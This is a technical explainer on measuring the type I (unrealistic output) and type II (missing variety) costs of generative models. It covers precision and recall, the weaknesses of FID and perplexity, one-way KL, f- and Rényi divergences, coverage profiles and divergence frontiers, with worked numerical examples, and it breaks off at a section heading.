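# Type I and type II costs: judging a generative model against real data

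## What the two costs are

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text or other data after training on real examples. It can fail by producing things that real data would hardly ever contain, such as a face with three eyes, or by never producing things that real data does contain, such as faces in profile. Researchers call the loss from unrealistic output the type I cost and the loss from missing variety the type II cost. A model can have either cost without the other. For example, a program that returned the same realistic portrait every time would have no type I cost and a type II cost close to the maximum.

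*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring the two losses separately, because the scores then in common use combined them into one number. The labels "type I" and "type II" appear in two 2021 papers that share several authors. *MAUVE*, by Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, deals with text, and *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, by Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, deals with the statistics of comparing a model with real data.

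### A model as a distribution

Evaluators of translation or summarisation software usually compare each output with a reference text that a person wrote for the same input. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that this comparison fails for open-ended writing, where one prompt has many good continuations. A single output also gives almost no information about the type II cost. For example, one sensible paragraph about the weather doesn't show whether the model ever writes about anything else.

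The alternative is to treat the model as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output. Here, P is the distribution of real data and Q is the distribution of the model's outputs. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, and the mass of a set of outcomes is their total probability. If a model trained on handwritten digits never draws a 7, then 7s are in the support of P but not of Q.

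For text, Q depends on both the trained network and the decoding algorithm. The network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the decoding algorithm picks one. Top-K sampling restricts the choice to the K most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Both methods give every other token a probability of zero at that step, which shrinks the support of Q. The same network can therefore have different costs under different decoding settings, because each setting defines a different Q.

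Nobody has a formula for P, so we can't calculate the probability that a person would write a given paragraph. We have only paragraphs that people wrote. Whether we can calculate probabilities under Q depends on the model. A language model can compute the probability of a given text, but a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones, produces images without giving their probabilities. Pillutla and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluator has only independent samples from P and from Q.

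The support is harder to determine from a sample than its definition suggests. An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, so an outcome missing from the sample may still be in the support. The definitions below use the true P and Q, which every practical measure has to approximate.

### The definitions

Liu and colleagues define the type I cost as the mass of Q that has low or zero probability under P. The type II cost is the mass of P that Q does not adequately capture. (The preprint by Liu and colleagues prints these two descriptions the wrong way round in its defining sentence, although its next paragraph has them right. Quotations from the preprint can therefore contradict the published paper.)

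The definitions are exact when P and Q each spread their mass evenly over their supports. The type I cost is then the share of Q outside the support of P, and the type II cost is the share of P outside the support of Q. For less regular distributions, "low" and "adequately" can be defined in different ways, and these differences cause much of the disagreement among measures.

In text, the standard example of a type I cost is endless repetition. A model that ends a news story by writing the same sentence forty times has put probability on something that people almost never write. A type II cost is harder to see. The sentence "My aunt keeps her spare keys in the piano stool" is unusual, but anyone might write it. If nucleus sampling drops the token "piano" at that point, the model can never produce the sentence.

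When a generator draws handwritten digits, any squiggle that no reader could identify adds to its type I cost. A generator that draws every digit except 7 has a type II cost, even if all its drawings are flawless.

A person reading a model's outputs can spot individual bad ones but can't tell from the outputs what is missing. HUSE, an earlier evaluation method that Pillutla and colleagues discuss, uses human judges only for type I errors. For type II errors, it uses the probability that the model assigns to human text, which becomes problematic when a decoding method gives some of that text a probability of zero.

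### A five-outcome example

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Suppose that there are only five possible outcomes, which could be five kinds of picture.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (real data) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Q (model) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The model produces outcome 5 with probability 0.2, but that outcome never occurs in the real data. This is a type I cost of 0.2, the share of Q's mass that lies where P has none. Outcomes 3 and 4 make up 0.3 of the real data and the model never produces them, which is a type II cost of 0.3.

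Sajjadi and colleagues get the same figures by splitting each distribution at the shared support, which here is outcomes 1 and 2. The shared support holds 0.8 of Q and 0.7 of P. They count the remaining 0.2 of Q as a loss of precision and the remaining 0.3 of P as a loss of recall.

The 0.2 and 0.3 are only the part of the costs that comes from the supports. P and Q also differ inside the shared part. Among pictures of kinds 1 and 2, about 57% of the real ones are of kind 1, compared with 62.5% of the model's. One could call this difference a type I cost, since the model makes too many pictures of kind 1, or a type II cost, since it gives too small a share to kind 2. Sajjadi and colleagues found no reason to prefer either reading, and they replaced the single pair of numbers with a curve of possible pairs.

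Probabilities add up to one, so whatever Q has too much of in one place it must lack in another. In the table, both the total surplus and the total shortfall are 0.3. The two costs can still differ, because a surplus can fall on outcomes that are common in real data, where it doesn't make the output less realistic. For example, let P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (1, 0). The model misses half of the real data, but everything it makes is realistic, so its type II cost is 0.5 and its type I cost is zero.

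### Other names for the same costs

The literature has several vocabularies for this distinction.

| Vocabulary | Type I cost | Type II cost |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | Low precision | Low recall |
| Fidelity and diversity | Low fidelity | Low diversity, or low coverage |
| Modes | Mode invention | Mode dropping |

High precision means a low type I cost, and high recall means a low type II cost. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, define precision as the probability that a random generated image falls within the support of the real distribution. Recall is the probability that a random real image falls within the support of the model's distribution. In the five-outcome example, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.7. *CADMA* (2026), a paper on assessing image generators, pairs precision with fidelity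 and recall with diversity.

A mode is a peak in a distribution, or loosely a cluster of similar outcomes, such as all the 7s. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) illustrates mode invention as partial precision with full recall, and mode dropping as full precision with partial recall. These two terms are narrower than the others, since a slightly smudged 7 lowers fidelity without being a new mode.

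"Diversity" here means coverage of the variety in P. A model that produced a different pattern of random static every time would be diverse in the everyday sense but would cover none of the real data. Some researchers measure the variety of a model's output without any reference data, but this does not measure the type II cost.

The letters also vary between papers. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) uses P for the text under evaluation and Q for the reference text, the reverse of the convention here.

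The terms "type I" and "type II" come from hypothesis testing, where a statistician decides whether to reject a default assumption. A type I error is rejecting the assumption when it is true, and a type II error is keeping it when it is false. Both are usually reported as the probability of making the error. The costs of a generative model are amounts of probability in the wrong place and involve no such decision, and Liu and colleagues note that the costs they study differ from the errors of testing. A type I cost of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting anything, although the two subjects are formally linked.

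The borrowed labels are easier to understand as false positives and false negatives. Pillutla and colleagues call a text positive if a person might plausibly write it and negative if people would hardly ever write it. A false positive (type I) is then a negative text to which the model gives high probability, and a false negative (type II) is a plausible text that the model cannot produce.

### Why one symmetric score hides the difference

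The most widely reported score for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which dates from 2017. An evaluator computes it from a set of real images and a set of generated ones. Inception, a network trained to classify images, first turns every image into an embedding, a vector of 2,048 numbers in which similar images lie close together. The evaluator then finds the mean m and the covariance matrix C of each set of vectors. The covariance records how widely the vectors spread and in which directions. The last step treats each set as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and covariance, and computes the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, a measure of how far one must move the mass of one to turn it into the other. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the formula, in which Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal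 entries:

FID = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + Tr( C_P + C_Q − 2 (C_P^½ C_Q C_P^½)^½ )

A lower score is better. With one number per image instead of 2,048, the formula reduces to (m_P − m_Q)² + (s_P − s_Q)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the means agree and the real data has a standard deviation of 1. A model with a standard deviation of 0.8, whose outputs are too close together, scores 0.04. A model with a standard deviation of 1.2, whose outputs extend beyond the real data, also scores 0.04, because squaring the difference removes its sign.

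Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, observed nearly this in full-size embeddings. Chen moved the embeddings of real images towards or away from their mean. Shrinking their spread to 0.8 times the original gave almost the same FID as stretching it to 1.1 times. Embeddings shrunk to 0.9 scored lowest, at 19.43 against 19.50 for unaltered ones, so a mild loss of variety slightly improved FID with these samples of 2,500 images.

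The same thing happens with any symmetric score, meaning one that stays the same when P and Q are swapped. If we swap the distributions in the pure omission example, so that P = (1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the model misses nothing, but half of what it generates is invented. A symmetric score gives this model the same number as the one that omitted half of the data.

Sajjadi and colleagues found two real models that fit the description. Both were GANs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and both had an FID of 49. The first drew clear digits but only some of the ten, while the second drew all ten but made them blurry and badly formed. A digit classifier confirmed these differences. Its average confidence was 96.7% on the first model's images and 88.6% on the second's, and only the second model's images were spread over all ten digits.

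Two trained networks differ in many ways at once. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by using real photographs in place of model output. The researchers fixed P as five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and built a series of Qs with increasing numbers of classes. The four-class Q was missing one of P's classes, and the six-class Q had one extra. Every picture was real, so image quality played no part, and the two FIDs were still similar.

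FID responds to both kinds of failure, but the user doesn't choose how it balances them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four setups of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. One produced good faces with limited variety and another produced varied faces that were nearly all broken, yet their FIDs were almost equal. The broken faces would probably be less useful in almost any application. FID gave a lot of weight to variety in that comparison, but it can also be good despite a loss of variety when the real data has little to begin with. For BigGAN, another image generator, the same researchers found quite good FIDs for the classes "lemon" and "broccoli", although the model failed to reproduce much of the variation in both.

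Another weakness of FID is that it depends only on the mean and covariance, which very different distributions can share, as *MIND* (2026) notes. Chen exploited this by starting from noise and adjusting 512 images until their embeddings had roughly the mean and covariance of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, while a set of real photographs that Chen had held back scored 58.6. This shows that a low FID is compatible with an enormous type I cost, but it is little evidence of how often FID misleads in practice, because no ordinary generator is trained to produce such images. Some papers on new generators now report precision and recall beside FID. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which presents a single-step image generator, does so on the grounds that FID cannot indicate what a model is lacking.

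## Measuring each cost with a one-way divergence

Unlike a symmetric score, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence changes when we swap P and Q, and Pillutla and colleagues use its two directions as measures of the two costs. KL(Q‖P) stands for the type I cost and KL(P‖Q) for the type II cost:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Each sum runs over all outcomes x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Neither sum can be negative, and each is zero only when P and Q are equal. For continuous data, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

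Both formulas average the logarithm of a probability ratio, but over different samples. KL(P‖Q) averages over real data, so it is large when things that really occur have very low probability under the model. It gives zero weight to outcomes that never occur in real data. KL(Q‖P) averages over the model's output, so it is large when the model often produces things that are very rare in reality.

The zeros in the five-outcome example cause a problem that we discuss below. If we replace each zero with 0.001 and adjust two other entries so the probabilities still add up to one, we can see which outcomes dominate each sum.

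| Outcome | P | Q | Term in KL(P‖Q) | Term in KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.089 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.298 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 1.060 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.455 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | −0.005 | 1.060 |
| Sum | | | 1.42 | 1.16 |

Nearly all of KL(P‖Q) comes from outcomes 3 and 4, which the model almost never produces, while outcome 5 accounts for nearly all of KL(Q‖P) because the model produces it far more often than it occurs in the real data.

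### Fitting one peak to two

The two directions also lead to different fits when the model is too simple for the data. Suppose P is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model Q can only be a single Gaussian, so it cannot match P exactly.

The Gaussian that minimises KL(P‖Q) has the same mean and variance as P, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. It covers both peaks, but it puts about 25% of its samples between −1 and 1, where only about 2% of the real data lies. The Gaussian that minimises KL(Q‖P) sits almost exactly on one of the two peaks and ignores the other.

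| Fitted Gaussian | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, covering both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, on one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Many papers call KL(P‖Q) the forward KL and KL(Q‖P) the reverse KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes forward KL as encouraging "mode covering" and reverse KL as encouraging "mode seeking", the usual terms for these behaviours.

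Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, did a fit of this kind and got the wide Gaussian from KL(P‖Q), with much of its mass where there was no data. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, fitted a Gaussian to a different mixture and found a milder contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.83 under KL(P‖Q) and 1.63 under KL(Q‖P). Each model still did worse than the other on the divergence the other was trained on. The model trained on KL(Q‖P) had a KL(P‖Q) of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the model trained on KL(P‖Q). The model trained on KL(P‖Q) had a KL(Q‖P) of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the model trained on KL(Q‖P).

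The contrast between the two divergences depends on the model being unable to match P. If some setting of the model equals P, both divergences are zero there, so they lead to the same answer. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning with diffusion and flow models, suggests that such flexible models may weaken the contrast, but adds that the two objectives may still perform differently in practice.

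### Likelihood and perplexity

Developers train most language models by maximum likelihood: they adjust the network to give real text the highest possible probability. Evaluators then check the probability of real text that they held back from training. Both procedures use the cross-entropy, the average of −ln Q(x) over real data, which splits into two parts:

average of −ln Q(x) over P = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

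H(P) is the entropy of the real data, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Nobody knows its value for human text, but it is the same for every model, so if one model's cross-entropy is 20 nats lower than another's, its KL(P‖Q) is also 20 nats lower. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so it ranks models in the same order if the test set and tokenization are fixed.

Likelihood and perplexity therefore measure only the type II direction. As Pillutla and colleagues point out, computing test perplexity uses no samples from the model. Perplexity also becomes infinite under top-K or nucleus sampling if truncation excludes even one token of the test text. Evaluators usually avoid this by computing perplexity without truncation, but the result then describes a different Q from the one that produces the output.

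### A model that emits 99% noise

Theis and colleagues show how little a good likelihood reveals about samples, with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let G be an excellent model of images and let W be white noise. A new model Q uses G for 1% of its samples and W for the other 99%:

Q(x) = 0.01 G(x) + 0.99 W(x)

The noise term cannot be negative, so Q(x) is at least 0.01 G(x) for every image x. Taking logarithms gives

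ln Q(x) ≥ ln G(x) − ln 100

The new model therefore loses at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of log-likelihood per image. That is tiny for high-dimensional data such as CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, on which models can differ by thousands of nats. For text, the same loss over a passage of 1,000 tokens raises a perplexity of 20 to at most 20.1, even though 99 of every 100 passages the model generates are gibberish.

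The penalty isn't zero, however. If a share s of the model's output lies outside the support of P, KL(P‖Q) is at least −ln(1 − s), so a KL(P‖Q) close to zero would rule out a large type I cost. Evaluators can't make much use of this bound, because they know the cross-entropy but not H(P), so they can't tell how close KL(P‖Q) is to zero.

The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. A program that stores the training images and returns one at random, with imperceptible noise added, produces excellent samples but gives unseen real images a very low likelihood. If we use this program in place of W, the mixture's samples look realistic at least 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats below G's. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are "largely independent".

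They don't conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. Suppose we use the noisy mixture to fill in missing pixels in a real photograph. The visible pixels are far more probable under the model G than under the noise W, so the calculation gives almost all the weight to G. The result is nearly as good as G's own, and the noise matters only when we want samples from the mixture.

The argument is also about what likelihood permits, and nobody would train such a mixture on purpose. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that found a correlation between likelihood and how often people mistook a model's samples for real data. The experiment used small image patches and only models trained to minimise KL(P‖Q), and they warn that the correlation may disappear for models trained in other ways. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a related proof that if a language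 model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model fails to predict correctly.

### Scoring the model's own samples

KL(Q‖P) would expose the noisy mixture at once, since noise has next to no probability under P. The difficulty is that computing it requires the value of P for each of the model's samples, and P has no formula. A common substitute is generative perplexity, for which an evaluator generates text with the model and scores it with another language model R, typically GPT-2 Large. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the underlying cross-entropy in the same way as before:

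average of −ln R(x) over Q = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The entropy in this formula is that of the model under test, so it is no longer a constant. The score can fall because the text has become more realistic or because it has become less varied. A model gets the best possible score by always producing the sequence that is most probable under R.

To demonstrate the problem, Franca and Tong used a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web-text collection and gives the same output every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6. Plaid, a trained diffusion language model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7, and real text scored 17.1. Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each sample as a safeguard, but the program also passed that check, scoring higher than real text.

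Subtracting H(Q) would remove the flaw. An ordinary language model can give the probabilities of its own samples, so H(Q) is easy to estimate, and the only remaining error comes from the difference between R and P. Diffusion language models don't give the exact probability of their text, and Franca and Tong argue that directly estimating the entropy would take an infeasible number of samples. They propose a measure based on data compression. An evaluator fits one compressor to real text and another to generated text, then counts the extra bits each uses to encode held-out text of the other kind. The two counts approximate KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P).

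### Where one-way KL breaks down

In the original five-outcome example, P gives outcome 3 a probability of 0.2 and Q gives it zero, which makes the ratio P/Q, and therefore KL(P‖Q), infinite. Outcome 5 makes KL(Q‖P) infinite in the same way. One such outcome is enough, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite whether the model misses 30% of the real data or a billionth of it. Pillutla and colleagues note that the supports often differ in open-ended text generation, and avoid the problem by comparing P and Q with mixtures of the two.

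Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. With 0.001 in place of the zeros, KL(P‖Q) was 1.42. With 0.000001 it would be about 3.5, although the model misses roughly 30% of the real data in both cases.

The other limit is that neither direction isolates its own cost. In the pure omission example, P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (1, 0). Every sample is realistic, so the type I cost is zero, but

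KL(Q‖P) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The model produces the first outcome twice as often as it occurs in reality, and the formula counts that excess. More generally, if Q is P restricted to a part of the real data with mass m, KL(Q‖P) equals −ln m. A model that perfectly reproduced one-millionth of the real data would score 13.8 nats on the intended type I measure. Franca and Tong write that the reverse direction imposes no penalty for dropping modes, which is approximately but not exactly true when the dropped modes are small.

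KL(P‖Q) can also be positive when the model misses nothing. For P = (1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the model covers all the real data, but KL(P‖Q) is also ln 2 because half the model's probability goes to an outcome that never occurs in the data. The noise argument gives another example. If G equals P and the noise never resembles real data, the model covers everything, but KL(P‖Q) is 4.6 nats because the model gives each real image only a hundredth of its proper probability.

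### f-divergences

KL is one member of a large family. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f( P(x) / Q(x) )

The ratio u = P(x)/Q(x) is above 1 where the model produces too little and below 1 where it produces too much, so the shape of f determines how the divergence weighs the two failures. Nowozin and colleagues list the common choices of f. The table adds a multiple of u − 1 to some of these functions so that every outcome's contribution is zero or positive. This doesn't change any divergence's total, because P and Q both add up to one. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, belongs to the same family.

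| Divergence | f(u) | Penalty per unit of invented mass | Penalty per unit of omitted mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | u ln u − u + 1 | 1 | infinite |
| KL(Q‖P) | u − 1 − ln u | infinite | 1 |
| Pearson χ² | (u − 1)² | 1 | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | ½ \|u − 1\| | ½ | ½ |

Invented mass here is the part of Q where P is zero, and omitted mass is the part of P where Q is zero. The penalties are f(0) and the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. They explain the leak in the pure omission example, where the omitted half of the data adds 0.5 to KL(Q‖P) and the excess on the first outcome adds the remaining 0.19.

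The squared Hellinger distance and total variation stay finite even when P and Q have different supports. In the five-outcome example, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.506. The omitted outcomes contribute 0.3, the invented one 0.2, and outcome 1 the remaining 0.006. These parts correspond closely to the two costs, but the total is symmetric in P and Q.

Pearson χ² favours coverage more strongly than KL(P‖Q) does, because a square grows faster than u ln u. In the Gaussian fits by Nowozin and colleagues, it produced the widest model, with a standard deviation of 1.93. It also penalised the narrow model trained with KL(Q‖P) most heavily, with a score of 1.40 compared with 0.65 for the model trained on Pearson χ² itself.

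### Rényi divergences

The Rényi divergences put the balance between the costs under the control of one number, the order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, D_α approaches KL(P‖Q). The survey *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that D_α never decreases as α grows. A larger α gives more weight to the outcomes where P/Q is largest. When 0.001 replaces the zeros in the five-outcome example, D_α(P‖Q) is 0.49 at α = ½, 1.42 at α = 1 and 3.92 at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches 5.30, the logarithm of the largest ratio, 200.

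*Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues, 2020) describes higher orders as "less forgiving" and illustrates this with two Gaussians. If Q is narrower than P, D_α(P‖Q) grows faster at high orders. The formula for Gaussians with the same mean gives an infinite divergence at order 2 once Q's standard deviation falls to about 71% of P's, whereas KL(P‖Q) stays finite however narrow Q becomes.

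Orders below 1 behave differently. They stay finite as long as the supports overlap, and they satisfy

D_α(P‖Q) = α/(1 − α) × D_{1−α}(Q‖P)

At order ½ the two directions are equal. Below ½, D_α(P‖Q) behaves more and more like KL(Q‖P), so lowering the order shifts the weight from the type II cost to the type I cost. As the order approaches 0, D_α(P‖Q) becomes −ln of the share of Q that lies in the support of P. In the original five-outcome example, this is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and the other direction gives −ln 0.7, or 0.36. These are the negative logarithms of support-based precision and recall. In this limit, the type I figure for pure omission is exactly zero, as it should be.

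Order 0 separates the costs because it depends only on the supports. A model that gave a tenth of the real data a probability of one in a trillion would therefore have a perfect type II score.

### The coverage profile

A different approach is to count the outcomes at which the ratio P/Q exceeds a threshold, without asking by how much. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile at a scale N as

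Cov_N = the probability that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N, when x comes from P

Cov_N is the share of real data that the model underweights by a factor of N or more. Lower values are better, despite the name. For a language model, the data are responses to prompts, and the share is also averaged over prompts. In the five-outcome example, Cov_N is 0.3 for every N above 1, which equals the type II cost. If we swap P and Q, the same formula measures the type I cost, and it gives zero for pure omission at any N above 2.

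The threshold N matters in practice for best-of-N sampling, which draws many responses from a model and keeps the best. A good response that is N times rarer under Q than under P takes about N times as many draws to find. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) states one version of the result. If Cov_N is at most ½, then 2N ln(1/ε) draws are enough to bring the expected reward to within Cov_N + ε of the expected reward under P. The noisy mixture has a Cov_N of 1 up to N = 100 and zero beyond it, so it is a very poor model for someone who draws one sample but usable for someone who can draw several hundred and recognise a good one.

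Chen and colleagues describe the profile as a refinement of KL(P‖Q). Both describe the same quantity, ln(P/Q) for a random piece of real data. KL is its mean and the coverage profile is the size of its upper tail. A low mean limits the tail:

Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q) / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

With the earlier KL(P‖Q) of 1.42, the bound on Cov_N at N = 50 is 0.48, and the true value is 0.30. A small Cov_N does not guarantee a small KL(P‖Q), because KL(P‖Q) is a mean and a very small part of the data can make it enormous. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of one in 1,000 and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the outcome never appears, and maximum likelihood then gives it a probability of zero. In that case KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for any N of 2 or more.

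The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. Suppose 90% of problems have answer A, 10% have answer B, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. If it gives each answer a probability of 50%, KL(P‖Q) is 0.69, and Cov_8 is zero because the model underweights no correct answer by more than a factor of 2. If it moves to 90% for A and 10% for B, KL(P‖Q) falls to 0.33, but Cov_8 rises to 0.1 because the model now underweights the correct answer by a factor of 10 on problems whose answer is B.

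Chen and colleagues built an experiment on this pattern. They trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs, each with four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs the correct path followed one rule, and in 10% it followed the opposite rule. The graph determined which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn at that stage. KL(P‖Q) fell throughout training. The coverage profile improved at first, then got worse as the model concentrated on the more common rule. For large N, the profile was also a better predictor than KL(P‖Q) of pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct.

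In a second experiment, the paths varied in length and the model couldn't learn a small share of the graphs. KL(P‖Q) at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, because every extra step on an unlearnable path added to the sum. The coverage profile did not grow, because it counts each of those paths only once, however long it is.

Malladi and colleagues found a similar divergence in a full-size language model, OLMo-3 7B. Their training method skips examples that the model has already learned well. In a graph task, it gave a worse cross-entropy than standard training but a better pass@8. On mathematics and programming, pass@16 rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test, by up to 16.8 percentage points, while single-attempt results were mixed. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the models trained this way did better on single attempts in all five comparisons.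 *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning needs this initial coverage. A model that had first learned the correct derivation reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

However, pass@16 is a narrower test than the coverage profile. A model passes if it finds one correct answer to each problem, even if it never produces the other ways people solve it. The graph experiments measure coverage of P itself, while the OLMo-3 results measure coverage of correct answers.

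Like KL, the coverage profile depends on P(x), so evaluators generally cannot compute it for real text. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament for choosing among several versions of a model. For each candidate and rival, the evaluator finds the share of held-out real data to which the rival assigns at least N times the candidate's probability. The winner is the candidate whose largest share against any rival is smallest. The evaluator needs every candidate's probability for every text, and GANs and diffusion language models do not supply these probabilities.

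## Putting both costs on one curve with divergence frontiers

At least one of the two KL divergences is infinite whenever P and Q have different supports. Djolonga and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far P and Q each are from a third distribution, R. Each R gives a pair of numbers, and the pairs that no other R can improve on form a curve, which they call a divergence frontier.

### Where to put R

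Djolonga and colleagues start with uniform distributions. Suppose real pictures come in eight equally common kinds, and the model generates six kinds equally often, five of which are real. One of the model's six kinds is not real, so its type I cost is 1/6. The model never generates three of the eight real kinds, so its type II cost is 3/8.

We can spread R evenly over the five shared kinds. The invented kind is then the part of Q outside R, and the omitted kinds are the part of P outside R. We can also spread R over all nine kinds that appear in either distribution. The invented kind is then the part of R outside P, and the omitted kinds are the part of R outside Q. Both choices reveal both costs, but comparing R with Q reveals the invented kind under the first choice and the omitted kinds under the second.

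Real distributions rarely have such sharp edges, so Djolonga and colleagues let R be any distribution and use the order of the arguments in the divergence to keep R in the right region.

| Frontier | Pair of divergences | Where R must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | KL(R‖Q) and KL(R‖P) | Inside the overlap of P and Q |
| Inclusive | KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R) | Over everything in P or Q |

KL(R‖P) is infinite if R can produce something that P can't, and KL(P‖R) is infinite if R misses anything P can produce. This is the contrast between mode seeking and mode covering, except that R has two targets instead of one.

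A pair belongs to the frontier if no other R makes both numbers smaller. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) clarifies the exclusive definition by explicitly requiring R to stay within the supports of both P and Q. If P and Q don't overlap, no such R exists, and the paper defines the frontier as the single point (∞, ∞).

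Djolonga and colleagues define both frontiers for Rényi divergences of any order α, and they find that the best R is always a kind of weighted average of P and Q. With weight λ on P, the inclusive frontier has

R(x) ∝ ( λ P(x)^α + (1−λ) Q(x)^α )^(1/α)

where ∝ means that we rescale the values to add up to one. For the exclusive frontier, 1 − α replaces α. (The proposition in the paper prints these two formulas the wrong way round, but its proof has them right.) At order 1, which is KL, the inclusive formula gives the ordinary mixture R_λ = λP + (1−λ)Q. The exclusive formula approaches the geometric mixture, which is proportional to P(x)^λ Q(x)^(1−λ). At infinite order, the exclusive frontier becomes the precision-recall curve after a change of scale. The rest of this section uses KL.

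### Why mixtures trace the inclusive frontier

Pillutla and colleagues give a short proof for the inclusive case. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 and look for the R that minimises

λ KL(P‖R) + (1−λ) KL(Q‖R)

If we subtract the value of this sum at R_λ, the terms ln P(x) and ln Q(x) cancel, leaving

Σ ( λP(x) + (1−λ)Q(x) ) ln( R_λ(x) / R(x) ) = KL(R_λ‖R)

This KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if R equals R_λ, so the mixture is the unique minimiser. If some other R made both divergences smaller, it would also make the weighted sum smaller, which is impossible, so every mixture gives a point on the frontier. Both divergences are convex in R, so every best trade-off minimises the weighted sum for some λ, and the frontier therefore has no other points between its two ends.

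In the five-outcome example, P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.2). The equal mixture is

R = (0.45, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.1)

Outcome 2 has the same probability in all three distributions and contributes nothing, so

KL(Q‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.2 ln 2 ≈ 0.191

KL(P‖R) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.3 ln 2 ≈ 0.161

Both numbers are finite, although both one-way divergences between P and Q are infinite. An R that gave each outcome a probability of 0.2 would give 0.580 and 0.330, which are both worse. Other values of λ give other points on the frontier.

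| λ | KL(Q‖R_λ) | KL(P‖R_λ) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.610 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.347 | 0.149 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.176 |
| 0.75 | 0.359 | 0.062 | 0.136 |
| 0.9 | 0.560 | 0.022 | 0.076 |

Both divergences stay finite because R_λ mixes P and Q with weights λ and 1−λ. R_λ gives every outcome at least λ times the probability P gives it, so KL(P‖R_λ) can't exceed ln(1/λ). Likewise, KL(Q‖R_λ) can't exceed ln(1/(1−λ)). At λ = 1/2, both limits are ln 2, about 0.693.

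The model that outputs 99% noise comes close to both limits. If its remaining 1% matches P exactly and the noise never resembles real data, KL(Q‖R) is 0.647 and KL(P‖R) is 0.683 at λ = 1/2. The noise hardly changed this model's log-likelihood, but the frontier shows that P and Q barely overlap.

### The frontier integral

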